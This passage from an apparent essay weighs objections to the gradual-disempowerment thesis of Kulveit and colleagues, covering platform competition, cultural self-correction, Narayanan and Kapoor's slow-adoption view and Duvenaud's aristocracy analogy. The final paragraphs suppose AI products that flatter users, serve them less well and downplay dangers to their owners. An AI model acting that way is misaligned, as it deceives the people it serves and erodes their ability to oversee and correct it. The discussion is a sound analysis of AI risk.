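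People can lose the ability to correct particular faults in their culture, and this is enough for the argument about gradual disempowerment. The objection works only against the broader idea that people ever steered culture as a whole.

Rival platforms and life offline make it unlikely that any single system will control a culture. A teenager may see one view of marriage on TikTok and hear another from her grandmother. But the argument is that people could lose control of their culture even without a single controller, partly because of competition. For example, a publisher that insists on human writers may lose customers to one that uses cheaper AI.

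Rivals protect people best when their goals differ, but most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. Language models may also make the same mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for providing businesses with access to language models in late 2025, and they warn that models with similar designs and training data will have similar blind spots. The grandmother is better protection because she isn't competing for viewing time, but she helps less if she gets her opinions from the same feed.

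### Whether people and institutions would correct the problem

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people can resist a culture that harms them. It accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that people will decide what sells if they still have most of the money. Those who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, while those who choose better will gain status and be copied by others.

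People's tendency to imitate success probably offers some protection. It works less well when harm takes years to appear, or when everyone is affected and there is nobody better off to copy. Feeds also influence whose lives look successful. An influencer may seem to be flourishing because her audience sees only the part of her life that she films.

Leaving is also harder than it sounds. In the phone experiment, most people wanted to cut back and had an easy way to do it, but they kept about 84% of their screen time. They may have valued most of that time, or not wanted to miss what their friends were discussing.

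Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even powerful AI will take decades to transform society, because organisations must change how they work before they can benefit much from it. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, since owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Institutions would therefore have time to notice problems and adapt.

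Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals or courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and rules slow change. It is weaker for culture, because someone can install an app in a minute without redesigning anything. Chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years, while Facebook took more than two years to begin correcting one ranking change. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that using an app is very different from depending on it for one's values.

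The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, so slow change also fits it. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to change the incentives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It argues that people will understand gradual problems much better once the problems start to appear, and will have powerful AI to help solve them.

### Whether the people in charge would lose control too

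*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly criticizes the argument for not explaining how everyone could lose power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. Most people might lose their influence, but the heads of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response.

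The critic therefore expects the danger to come instead from a few people holding extreme power or from AI systems that don't follow human intentions. The critic guesses that either catastrophe is ten times as likely as a case in which AI follows human intentions and everyone still loses power. In the notes, the critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since an AI that really served people might make better decisions than they do.

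In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about owners by comparing them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings also started with absolute power, and many of their successors became figureheads.

The comparison shows that owners can lose their position even when they can see it happening. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who had their own ambitions, and some kings gave up power because other kings had been executed. Neither case shows that owners would lose power to machines that weren't seeking it.

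Culture could help explain why owners might not protect themselves. The critic tries to build the strongest version of this argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, many companies compete to sell AI products that flatter their users and gradually serve them less well. Because people profit from these products, they adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anything humans do. They prefer AI advisers that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. A minority sees the problem, but it builds fewer AI companies and its share of the world's wealth shrinks.

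In this version, people could have truthful advice but no longer want it. It still assumes that AI serves people imperfectly and that customers keep buying it. People currently own the companies and control nearly all the money, so a few owners could direct a culture against the wishes of most people long before machines could sustain one without a human audience.
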